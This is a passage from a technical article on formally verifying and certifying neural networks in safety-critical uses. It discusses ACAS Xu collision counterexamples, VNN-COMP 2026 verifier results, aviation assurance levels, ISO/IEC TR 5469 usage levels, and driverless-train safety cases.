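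*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. If the blood concentration is *c* and the safe limit is *C*, the next dose must add at most *C* − *c* at its peak. Marabou can check this condition because it is linear in the network's output, while the proof assistant handles the curves that describe how the body absorbs and clears the drug. The proof rules out an overdose in a model that treats the body as a single container. It does not rule out underdosing, so a network that never gave any drug would pass.

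These proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work that found counterexamples to supposedly proved properties once rounding was included. The greater limit for classification is that Vehicle needs a condition to translate. Its developers say it is not easily applicable to computer vision or language, which lack a clear criterion of correctness.

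### Replacing the network or the camera

For vision, researchers have tried replacing the part of the system they cannot specify. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) does this for a lane-keeping car. Its abstraction replaces the camera and the perception network with a simple function that takes the car's true position and heading and returns a set of estimates the network might produce.

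They divide the positions and headings into up to 160 cells. In each cell, they find the centre of the set of estimates by regression on simulated images. They then make the set as large as possible without including any estimate that would make the controller steer further off course. A conventional program checker then confirms that the car is safe when this abstraction replaces the network.

The proof applies to the real network only if all the network's estimates fall inside the permitted sets, and Hsieh and colleagues could only measure how often they do. In several of the smallest cells, more than 90 percent of the estimates fell inside. The percentage was low near the centre of the lane, where the car has almost no error left to reduce and the permitted set is extremely small. The researchers consider this less of a problem because the car is already where it should be.

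Even a 90 percent match leaves one estimate in ten outside the proof, or two per second for a camera that delivers 20 images per second. Those estimates are not necessarily dangerous. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against treating the percentage as the probability that the car is safe, because their test images may not reflect how often each condition occurs on real roads.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) criticises related methods because they cannot quantify safety when perception breaks its assumed contract, and proposes calculating probabilities instead. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) also builds its abstraction from sample runs, then checks whether the resulting guarantee holds in a deployment setting, which a proof about the abstraction alone cannot show.

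A verifier can also keep the perception network and replace only the camera. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, verified emergency braking with an image generator that produces the images the camera would capture at each distance. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With grayscale images, they proved that the car stops in time from 6,536 cells and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38 percent of the cells undecided. The network does not cause every failure, because the modelled car needs about 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second even at full braking.

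This is a considerable advance, but the guarantee holds only for generated images, and nothing formally connects the generator to a real camera. The grayscale generator reproduces the average brightness of the scene but loses its structure. Akinwande and colleagues used a more faithful generator of colour images and decided just over 80 percent of the cells, but they also had to use a simpler perception network. In a separate comparison limited to 10 hours of processor time, they verified 120 cells for the simpler network but only 10 for a larger one that measured distance more than twice as accurately. A developer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

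### How far the use determines the specification

Seshia and colleagues acknowledge that their list of four uses is not exhaustive. It leaves out recurrent networks, which carry information from one input to the next, and networks for reinforcement learning. Omitting recurrent networks matters because they are harder to verify in principle. Bollig shows that no algorithm can answer some basic questions about them in every case.

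Reinforcement learning is a training method rather than a use, so a controller that learned by trial and error can still fall under end-to-end control. The controller in the emergency braking study learned this way, but it receives its distance estimate from a separate perception network, so the system does not fit neatly under either perception or end-to-end control. The frozen network on NASA's F-15 is also hard to classify, because it did the work of an ordinary program inside a closed loop.

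The survey notes that its categories of property also overlap. Individual fairness, for example, requires similar applicants to receive similar results. Its formula is nearly the same as the one for robustness but uses a different measure of similarity, so two assessors could put the same requirement in different categories.

A network's use narrows the choice of specification but does not determine it. The crosswind controller and Nvidia's self-driving network both turn sensor data directly into control commands. The crosswind controller has an exact condition because its two inputs are positions in metres and its surroundings follow a simple model. Nvidia's network takes in camera images, so no comparable condition is available. Collision-avoidance networks, whose inputs are measured distances, angles and speeds, also have precise specifications. The choice of specification seems to depend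 more on what the inputs mean and how well engineers can model the surroundings than on the use.

The four uses still help developers decide where a requirement belongs. For a perception network, the developer should write the requirement for the whole car and expect to need measurement as well as proof to connect it to the network. For a loan network, the developer can start with monotonicity and fairness. But someone has to choose the safe distance Δ, the size of the pixel changes *β* and the definition of fairness, and two systems with the same use may need different choices.

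## Sorting aviation networks by complexity and criticality

Darren Cofer, an engineer at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, sorted aviation networks on a grid in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). One axis is complexity, which ranges from a few bounded sensor values, like those of the crosswind controller, to camera images. The other is criticality, the harm a failure can do.

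Cofer placed nine aviation applications on the grid, including fuel measurement, equipment health monitoring and visual landing. A network that lands an aircraft by camera is both complex and critical, and Cofer saw no way yet to certify one. He argued that engineers could make progress immediately on networks of low criticality, however complex, and on networks of low complexity, up to the highest assurance level.

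### Why these two regions

At design assurance level D, where a failure has only minor effects, DO-178C treats software largely as a black box. Developers test it against its requirements, and none of the objectives at this level cover unintended functions. Cofer therefore expected the existing rules to be nearly sufficient for a network at this level. He suggested that developers might also have to describe the operational design domain, the training and test data, and the basic architecture.

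At higher levels, developers also have to justify the claim that training has introduced no unintended behaviour. Cofer thought this possible if the network takes a small number of well-defined sensor values, each with a known minimum and maximum. The evidence would cover generalisation (behaviour between the training examples) and stability (behaviour under small disturbances). Most verification researchers call stability "robustness", but Cofer reserves that term for behaviour near the edge of the operational design domain.

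Developers could provide this evidence through formal proof, conventional mathematics or extremely dense testing. The number of tests that dense testing requires grows rapidly with the number of inputs. With 100 test values per input, two inputs require 10,000 tests and five require ten billion. For a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, the number of tests would have more than 98,000 digits. With few inputs, engineers can also round every input to the nearest point on a fixed grid of tested values, so that the network never receives an untested input.

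Simple networks often do jobs that conventional software could do, and engineers use them to save memory or computing time. Networks are most useful for perception, but Cofer considered perception networks the hardest to verify because they are large and nobody can fully write down their requirements.

### A runway-sign reader at level D

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, describe a network that finds airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera. They imagined three systems built around it:

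- An aid reads signs aloud to the pilot. It is level D because the pilot can still see the signs and remains in control.
- A safety monitor warns the pilot about signs such as "do not enter" and brakes if the pilot does not react. It is level C.
- An autonomous aircraft uses the signs to find its way while taxiing. This system is level B or A, depending on the aircraft.

The network is equally complex in all three, so only its criticality changes.

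The team worked through level D. The network had to return the type and position of each sign with at least 95 percent precision, and conventional software then read the text. The team found no public collection of airport-sign images, so they generated pictures of four airports with a flight simulator and kept 500. They used 55 percent for training, 15 for choosing settings and 30 for testing. They also labelled about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube.

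Their analysis lists eleven development and verification objectives for level D. They set aside three because using a neural network changes little about them: defining the software architecture, loading the program, and checking that it works on the aircraft's computer. They met the other eight mostly by review and testing. The written requirements and the training images served as the high-level requirements, and reviewers checked both for accuracy and consistency. The team sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements so reviewers could confirm that every requirement had a test.

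A detection counted as correct if the type was right and the predicted box overlapped the true one by more than half. Further tests used darkness, poor visibility, and objects other than signs that had writing on them. In the dark, the network could either identify a sign correctly or report nothing. Early results fell short because some conditions had too few training images and some labels had inaccurate boxes. After corrections, average precision exceeded 99 percent on the simulated and real images combined.

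The team had about 200 test images, which is enough for a modest requirement. By the rule of three, 60 independent images without an error would support a claim of 95 percent accuracy. However, the researchers alternated between testing and retraining until the results were good enough, which makes the test images a less independent check.

A system can meet the objectives and still have gaps. The team calculated precision by dividing the number of correct detections by the number of signs present. False alarms do not lower this figure, so a network that reported signs everywhere could score 100 percent on the normal images, and its flaw would show only on the abnormal ones.

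The other gap is in distance. The system had to recognise signs less than 75 metres away, while the network had to recognise signs 10 to 30 pixels tall. A sign's height in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so for a sign of a given size this range covers only a threefold difference in distance. If it covered 25 to 75 metres, for example, a sign 15 metres away would fall outside it. The researchers chose the numbers arbitrarily for a hypothetical system, so the gap is not a defect in a product. But DO-178C has an objective for comparing software requirements with system requirements, and the team considered that objective implicitly satisfied because the network's requirements served as both.

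For level C and above, Dmitriev and colleagues list possible substitutes for the objectives a network cannot meet, including new measures of test coverage and monitors that detect abnormal conditions in flight. *Runway Sign Classifier* combines assurance methods specific to machine learning with changes to the architecture around the network.

### An estimator of bearing life

As a low-complexity example, Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Maintenance crews would use the estimate on the ground. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that formal methods provided concrete evidence about the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour.

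Collins also submitted three networks of this kind to VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. They have 60,000 to 262,000 weights and 400 to 800 inputs, which are sensor readings from successive moments. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe three kinds of property:

- Robustness tests alter between 2 and 16 readings by 5 to 40 percent and limit how far the estimate may move.
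- Monotonicity tests shift the readings by 5 to 20 percent and check that the estimate moves in the right direction. A more worn bearing should not get a longer predicted life.
- If-then tests require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs lie within given ranges.

The best tools prove such properties by calculating bounds and splitting the problem where the bounds are too loose. For example, a tiny network might have one input *x* between −1 and 1 and the output [*x*]₊ + [−*x*]₊, which must never exceed 1.5. Here [*z*]₊ again means *z* if positive and zero otherwise. Each bracket is at most 1, so a quick calculation gives an upper bound of 2, which is too loose to prove the limit. The tool then splits the range at zero. The first bracket is zero when *x* is negative and the second is zero when *x* is positive, so the output is at most 1 in both halves, which completes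 the proof. Large networks may need an enormous number of splits.

In 2026, seven tools decided all 62 tests of the bearing networks, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 17. A counterexample is not necessarily a dangerous fault, because some tests change readings by 40 percent, which might make a different estimate reasonable. A developer seeking certification would still have to explain each counterexample.

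The totals overstate how much these proofs cover, because the robustness and monotonicity tests apply only around chosen examples. The robustness tests also change at most 16 readings out of 400 or more, which is no more than 4 percent. EASA concludes that formal tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs. Collins is also working on the gaps between examples. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a way to bound the error on unseen inputs with a mathematical guarantee, instead of the statistical confidence level that the usual methods give.

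It is also unclear whether the estimator belongs in the low-complexity class. Its inputs are ordinary sensor values, but there are hundreds of them, which is hardly a small number, and Cofer gave no limit on the number of inputs. As a maintenance aid, the estimator also cannot show whether simple networks can reach level A.

### Collision avoidance with 45 small networks

ACAS Xu is a better test of that claim. It advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, so a mistake could be catastrophic. Its designers calculated the advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a large table. Researchers later compressed the table about a thousandfold by training neural networks to reproduce it.

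*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) explains that each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories: do nothing, turn weakly left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or turn strongly left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

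The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and time until the aircraft are at the same altitude (nine options). Each network has 13,000 weights and six layers of 50 nodes. With five bounded inputs, these networks clearly meet Cofer's description of low complexity.

Researchers wrote ten properties for the 45 networks. One requires the network to advise a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 tests. Early tools took between seconds and days per test, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 tests with a limit of 116 seconds for each. One of these tools, PyRAT, took between one and three seconds for each of the first 45 tests.

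The tools proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to 47. The 2026 competition also included 50 new monotonicity tests on ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found a counterexample in every test. Complete answers are therefore available for these networks, but many of those answers show that the property does not hold.

### Why proofs about each network do not prevent collisions

Even the proved properties are open-loop, meaning that each describes a single output of a single network. Bak and Tran examined the closed loop formed by the advisories and the aircraft's motion. They favoured the system by assuming that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally at the same altitude, which aviation calls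 a near mid-air collision.

They searched backwards from the collisions:

1. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the altitude difference was changing.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded those earlier situations to a grid, ran the networks on them, and kept only the ones in which the networks would have issued the advisory that led to the collision.
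4. They repeated this until no situations remained or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, where the system starts to act.

A trail that reaches this distance leads from a safe situation to a collision. The search found such trails within a minute, and collisions also occurred when the researchers replayed them on the original networks without rounding.

In one case, the intruder was approaching from behind and the drone was already moving clear of its path, but the system commanded a turn back into the path. In another, the drone was too slow to avoid a collision, even though the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range.

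A system can satisfy an open-loop property at every moment and still allow a collision. Suppose an intruder is 18.5 kilometres ahead of a drone and flying towards it at 335 metres per second, and the drone is flying towards the intruder at 35. They will meet in 50 seconds. The property requires a turn whenever an intruder is ahead and approaching.

1. In the first second, the network advises a strong left turn. This satisfies the property, and the drone's heading changes by 3 degrees.
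2. That advisory selects another network, which advises a strong right turn. This also satisfies the property, and the drone returns to its original heading.
3. The two networks continue to alternate. The drone's heading averages 1.5 degrees left of its original course, so over 50 seconds and 1,750 metres it moves only about 45 metres sideways.
4. The aircraft pass well within 150 metres of each other, which counts as a collision.

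Every output was a turn, as the property required, but the property did not require successive turns to go in the same direction or add up to enough distance.

One of the real counterexamples, which lasted 159 seconds, involved a similar reversal. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder was passing directly behind the drone, so the input for its direction jumped from −180 to +180 degrees, even though both values describe the same direction. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. A property of one network at one moment cannot rule out such a reversal, because a reversal involves two successive advisories.

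Simulation is unlikely to reveal most of these cases. In batches of 1.5 million random encounters at a constant altitude difference of zero, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the altitude difference was changing, they found about one in 21 million. Evaluators also usually compare total collisions with and without the system, so a system can do well by preventing many collisions even if it causes a few that would not otherwise have happened.

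The result concerns an early prototype. Bak and Tran analysed the networks rather than the table they compress, so the fault could lie in the table's advice or in its compression. For a version with rounded inputs, they proved safety when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. But they found a collision at 964 feet per second, and the proven range starts at about 1,100 kilometres per hour, which is faster than an airliner cruises.

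ACAS Xu partly supports Cofer's claim, because the search was feasible only because there were so few inputs. Low complexity lets engineers find out whether a network is safe, but a certifier also has to make sure that the engineers examine the whole encounter, which classifying a network by its inputs does not ensure.

### A monitor and a backup controller

Engineers can also accept that a network will sometimes be wrong and limit the consequences with run-time assurance, in which a monitor can switch control to a conventional backup. The standard ASTM F3269 describes this arrangement for aircraft.

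Cofer presents a collision-avoidance demonstration in which a network and a conventional backup each propose a route. A monitor predicts the intruder's path and the aircraft's path under each proposed route, checks the distance between them, and selects a route. The engineers included a deliberately defective network in their tests.

Cofer also reports on a Boeing collision-avoidance network that was analysed with the verifier Marabou. The network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction and less than 2,750 metres away. At the minimum distance, however, it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder. Such a fault need not cause a collision if a monitor detects the danger while the backup still has time to act.

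This condition is harder to meet for ACAS Xu, which issues one advisory per second instead of a complete route. The monitor could check every second whether the backup could still avoid the intruder after one more second of the network's advice, and switch to the backup if it couldn't. This would prevent the fatal turn in the tail chase, as long as the monitor's assumptions about the intruder hold. It would not help an aircraft that has no escape route when the intruder first comes within range.

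A backup can also change a network's place on the grid. Dmitriev and colleagues suggest that a second, dissimilar component could lower the sign reader's level from C to D. A suitable backup may need a lot of storage, though. For ACAS Xu, the obvious backup is the original table, but researchers introduced the networks to avoid storing it.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 8 teams and 25 sets of tests in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. Its winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 tests in the main track, or 94 percent. The table shows its results on six sets from Ladner and colleagues.

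| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Bearing life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing, with an image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Image classification (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classification (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
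| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The winner proved all 18 properties of VGG16, a network far larger than the limit commonly assumed for formal verification. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), for example, describes formal verification as intractable beyond a few thousand nodes because the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. The cases that engineers care about may be easier than the hardest ones.

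A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many weights as VGG16, but 77 of their 200 tests remained undecided. Transformers combine their inputs through more complicated operations, which makes tight bounds harder to calculate. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the organisers of the transformer tests removed the easy ones, while some VGG16 tests change only one pixel.

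The competition includes a smaller network similar to the runway-sign reader. Both use versions of YOLO v2, which finds objects in images, but the competition version has a much smaller core and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels instead of 128 by 128. The winner proved 66 of the 72 properties for this network. Each property requires that at least one box still identify the object correctly after any small change to the image.

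The line between simple and complex networks has therefore moved considerably if complexity means size, but much less if it means the difficulty of stating what the network should do. The proofs about VGG16 cover small changes to 18 selected images, so they do not establish that the network recognises objects in other images. A developer of a visual landing system could now prove more properties than in 2023, but would still lack a complete set of properties to prove. Verification of the taxiing network avoids part of this problem by replacing the camera with a generator, but this has the same limitation as in the emergency-braking study.

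Verification has progressed further on closed loops with few variables. Two sets of tests combine a controller with a model of the system it controls to check whether the system stays safe or stable. One set covers control tasks with two to six variables, and the other covers a small quadrotor aircraft. The winner decided all 92 tests. These results are closer to the evidence ACAS Xu lacked, although neither set involves switching among 45 networks.

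Certifiers also need to know whether they can trust the tools. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner for one such answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, decided 3,108 tests and received no such penalties. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

The absence of penalties is limited evidence, because the competition accepts a reported proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tests, 77 more than the winner, and no other tool refuted any of them. For a level A system, a certifier would want a proof that a separate program can check line by line. The organisers have made such proofs a long-term goal.

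## Usage levels and technology classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report written for industrial safety systems, also has two axes, but they differ from those of Cofer's grid. The usage level indicates how directly AI affects a safety function, and the technology class indicates whether known methods can assure the AI technology. ISO and IEC published the report in 2024, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition.

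The scheme belongs to functional safety, the part of safety engineering that covers equipment that must work correctly to keep people from harm. A safety function brings a machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. For example, a light curtain stops a press when a hand breaks the beam. The main standard for such functions is IEC 61508, which uses safety integrity levels (SILs). Established functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

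### Six usage levels and one network

TR 5469 defines the usage levels as follows:

- **A1:** AI works inside a safety system and can make decisions for the system's function automatically.
- **A2:** AI works inside a safety system but cannot make such decisions. It may run diagnostics, for instance.
- **B1:** Engineers use AI only while developing the safety system, and the function they develop with it can make automated decisions.
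- **B2:** Engineers use AI only during development, and the function cannot make automated decisions.
- **C:** AI is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act.
- **D:** AI is not part of a safety function and has no effect on one, because the designers have separated the two well enough.

Suppose a company trains a network to find people in camera images and uses it around a robot arm in a factory. The weights are identical in all four of these roles:

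| Role | Level | Result if the network misses a person |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the arm when someone comes close | A1 | The arm keeps moving towards the person |
| Checks the laser scanner that stops the arm | A2 | A faulty scanner may stay in service |
| Picks out recordings for testing the scanner's stop function | B2 | The tests may lack a case that would have exposed a fault |
| Logs near misses on a computer that cannot send anything to the safety system | D | The log is incomplete |

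Small changes to the setup can move the network to another level. When used to check the scanner, it might alert a technician if it detects a person the scanner has not reported. If the alert also stopped the arm, the network would be making the decision, and the level would be A1. TR 5469 adds that the evaluation of a diagnostic can depend on whether safety relies on it or it is one minor contributor among many.

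The near-miss log stays at level D only as long as nobody bases safety decisions on it. If managers used the log to decide how close people may work to the arm, they could allow too short a distance because entries were missing. The network would then affect safety indirectly, which is level C.

Choosing tests is harder to classify, because the definitions of B1 and B2 depend on what "the function" means. B2 seems to fit if it means the set of tests, which involves no automated decisions, but B1 seems to fit if it means the stop function under test, which acts automatically. Using a language model to write the stop function's code would be a clearer case of B1.

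### Three answers for eighteen combinations

The second axis has three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For class III, the standards are not enough and no known additional methods can achieve that reduction.

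Six usage levels and three classes give eighteen combinations, but the table in TR 5469 contains only three different answers:

1. At level D, developers can apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards, whatever the technology class.
2. At levels A1 to C, they can do the same for class I technology. For class II they need an "appropriate set of requirements", which combines the existing concepts with additional measures.
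3. At levels A1 to C, no suitable set of methods for class III technology was known when the report came out.

Level D is permissive because only the partition, not the network, has to be assured under the existing standards. The partition might be a hypervisor, a program that keeps other programs on the same computer apart. The person detector could qualify even if it were quite bad at finding people.

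At levels A1 to C, the table allows only frozen networks, which finish learning during development. Level D also allows adaptive networks, which keep learning in service. The near-miss logger could therefore retrain itself every night, but the same network could not do so if it controlled the stop. A later clause is less strict and only recommends that developers consider learning systems very carefully before using them at levels A to C.

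Usage levels don't measure criticality. A network that stops a slow conveyor belt and one that stops a train are both at A1, although a failure of the train network could kill far more people. A developer still needs a hazard analysis to determine the required SIL.

### One component, several classes

TR 5469 divides an AI component into layers. The hardware and machine code are at the bottom, with libraries of arithmetic routines above them and the trained model near the top. Different layers can belong to different technology classes. TR 5469 classifies typical C++ libraries as class I and describes deep learning models as more likely to be class II or III.

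A library routine might multiply a node's inputs by its weights and add the products. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −1, it must return −2. An engineer can specify the right result for any numbers, then review and test the code as with other software. But if the second weight should have been +1, the routine will still return −2, and the network may miss a person. Reviewing the library cannot reveal this error because it is in the model.

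An annex considers which of the software techniques in IEC 61508 still work. Rules about pointers and recursion apply to libraries but are very difficult to apply to models. Limits on module size need a new unit, such as nodes or layers instead of lines of code. Code coverage still applies, but it reveals less about a model than about ordinary software.

Developers can also use different tools for training and deployment. They commonly train networks with TensorFlow, a general software package that is difficult to certify. TensorRT, which TR 5469 describes as certified, converts the trained model into the program that runs on the machine.

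Some models are class I. Engineers can usually follow the existing standards for a simple model whose parameters they choose by hand. They may also be able to treat a learned model as class I if they can analyse it after training and extract the rule it follows. The small loan network that always returns the larger of its two inputs would qualify even if an algorithm had set its weights, because engineers can work out the rule on paper. Most neural networks have parameters too complex for this kind of analysis.

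### From properties to acceptance criteria

When developers cannot directly show that a technology complies with existing standards, TR 5469 offers a method with three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from it (which includes training), and producing outputs. At each stage, developers decide which properties they need, divide each property into topics, then choose methods for each topic and set acceptance criteria. They then have to connect these criteria to a general standard of acceptable risk through an overall argument, for example in an assurance case. One such standard is that a new system should be at least as safe as the one it replaces.

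Annex B applies the method to a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. Cameras send images to a network, which estimates the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Conventional software turns these distances into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything is too close and stops the motor if necessary. The network is at level A1. The conventional parts need no new method, because existing standards cover them.

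The example lists six properties, including robustness, with questions about each. For domain shift, the developers must ask what happens if the warehouse differs from the places where they collected the training images. For verifiability, one topic is how to assess the network's performance. The developers have to define a correct output and the range of inputs to evaluate, then measure performance for pixels, images, sequences of images and whole data sets.

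The choice of measure makes a large difference. A 640-by-480 image has 307,200 pixels, and a person's leg might occupy 3,000 of them. If the network got every distance right except those on the leg, more than 99 percent of the pixels would be correct, yet the robot might not stop. A criterion for whole images would count this as a failure. A criterion for sequences could also limit how many such failures occur in a row.

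Other topics include how to relate the network's performance to existing standards for safety sensors and how to decide when verification is complete. The suggested evidence includes test plans, independently reviewed results and stopping criteria that the developers set in advance. The example gives no numerical limits. It also isn't entirely consistent, because it introduces transparency as the sixth property but then assigns explainability to a stage instead, and the report treats the two as different properties.

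Annex B also includes more specific suggestions about data, in an example of a car's pedestrian-detection network. Two people might label each image independently, and a third might label a random 10 percent. A reviewer can easily check whether a developer did this, but the example does not specify how much disagreement between labellers is acceptable.

Developers can also change the architecture around the network. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation of the draft, describes three arrangements. A conventional backup can take over, or a supervisor can keep the network's actions within safe limits. If neither is possible, several networks can vote. The presentation suggests using networks that differ in their training data, labelling rules and hardware, among other things, so that they are less likely to share a fault.

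### A class that reports the result

In the warehouse example, the developers first identify the properties and then look for methods that satisfy them. They conclude that the network is class II only after finding methods for every property. The definitions require this order because class II and class III differ only in whether adequate methods are known. The class is therefore a result of the assurance analysis, and developers cannot use it to tell whether a network can be assured until most of that analysis is done.

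The class depends on the application as well as the technology, because class II requires methods that achieve the "necessary" risk reduction, and how much is necessary varies by application. The same person detector might be class II on a slow warehouse robot, where a modest reduction is enough, and class III on a fast train. Both axes of the table therefore depend on the hazard analysis, which is not shown on either axis.

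The class can also change with research. Early verification tools could not finish some of the ACAS Xu tests that the best tools now complete. A network can therefore move from class III to class II without a change to its weights. That is reasonable if the class summarizes what engineers know how to do at a given time, but it means a regulator could not publish a lasting list of class II technologies.

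The class label has some value as a summary. A finding of class III gives a clear reason to redesign the system, perhaps by moving the network to level D. But TR 5469 sets no threshold for how well a method must work to count as adequate, so two assessors could agree on all the facts about the warehouse robot and still disagree about its class.

### Requirements without a list

For class II at levels A1 to C, the table lists only an "appropriate set of requirements". According to a footnote, developers establish this set for each usage level from existing standards, with additional considerations from four clauses that review the literature. The footnote refers to Annex B for examples, but both examples there are at level A1. A developer who uses a class II network for diagnostics or for choosing tests has no example to follow and no indication of how much less evidence would be enough.

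Another annex sorts measures by whether requirements are low, middle or high. For making a network robust, the measures for low requirements include cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The measures for high requirements also include calculating how far an input can change before the network's output changes.

For middle requirements, the data should cover every pair of relevant attribute values. For example, a person detector might have to handle five attributes, such as lighting and posture, with four possible values each. That gives 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen images can include every pair. A reviewer could check exactly whether a dataset meets this rule, although 16 images alone would be weak evidence about a safety function. The annex does not connect its low, middle and high requirements to usage levels or SILs, so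 developers have to decide which group applies.

TR 5469 presents the table as an example meant to provide insight, and Nemko, a certification company, explains that a technical report offers guidance rather than mandatory requirements. Defenders of the scheme can therefore reply that it is not meant to settle these matters. This is a fair answer to anyone who expected a complete standard, but it is less persuasive when developers use the table to justify a design, as some already have.

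### A hydrogen forecaster at level D

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) uses the scheme to classify a system for ships that take on hydrogen fuel. If hydrogen leaks, one model estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings, and another forecasts how the gas will spread. In tests on an open dataset of hydrogen releases in a channel, the leak rate estimates were off by an average of 0.052 grams per second. Operators see the forecast with its uncertainty and can act before the concentration becomes dangerous. An independent conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves when the hydrogen reaches its flammability limit.

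Flehmig and colleagues assign the AI to level D because the shutdown system does not depend on the forecast. But they built the AI to help operators avoid an emergency shutdown, and if it works, the shutdown system will have to act less often. TR 5469 gives almost exactly this case as its example of level C: an AI technique that increases or decreases the demands on a safety system. Its clause on human supervision allows either C or D for systems that help a supervisor foresee the results of a decision.

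If the models are assigned to level D, existing standards are sufficient and the models may continue to learn in service, which Flehmig and colleagues mention as an advantage. At level C, the models would have to be frozen, and if they are class II, the developers would need an appropriate set of requirements for them.

Level C seems the better fit. The separation ensures that a wrong forecast cannot disable the shutdown, but operators can still rely on the forecast. If it is too optimistic, they may wait when they would otherwise have acted, and the last layer of protection has to work more often.

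### Driverless trains

Railways are a more demanding test, because a driverless train needs AI in a safety function. Underground trains already run without drivers, but on closed tracks. The German research project safe.trAIn (2022–2025) worked on a regional train that has to detect people and large obstacles on open track. By the definitions in TR 5469, a detector that can brake such a train automatically is at level A1.

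*Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* (Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß), the final report of Siemens Mobility's part of the project, describes a review of more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources. The project found too little experience with most of them to recommend how to apply them at a particular SIL. The railway software standard EN 50716 advises against using AI. The team also classified its planned system with a draft of TR 5469 and concluded that developers should divide the problem into smaller parts, use conventional safety methods wherever possible and reduce the complexity left to machine learning. This advice is sensible, but it came from the draft's warning about models that are too complex to analyse and is not a set of requirements.

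The numerical target came from risk analyses, which led the team to decide that the system may fail to detect at most 1 percent of dangerous obstacles. The team equates this with SIL 2. Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, explains that the goal was for the system to be as good as a driver overall. Zeller also notes that standards contain no generally accepted method for showing that AI meets a SIL, so developers have to show it case by case.

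Claiming a miss rate of at most 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 independent encounters without a miss, by the rule of three. A regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, so one train would need more than 300 years of service to collect them. The project therefore relied on recorded data and simulated scenarios, and the evidence is limited by how closely they resemble real encounters.

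The project also combined different sensors and detectors, some with AI and some without. If a camera detector and a laser detector each missed one person in ten, and their misses were independent, together they would miss one in a hundred and just meet the target. Fog that affected both sensors would make their misses correlated, and the combined miss rate could be much higher.

The project listed 22 concerns about AI, such as inaccurate labels, to organise the remaining evidence. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) shows how developers divide each concern into goals, derive verifiable requirements, then apply measurements and countermeasures. This process closely resembles the route from properties to acceptance criteria in TR 5469 and also leaves the content to each project. The project produced a concept for a safety case rather than a complete one.

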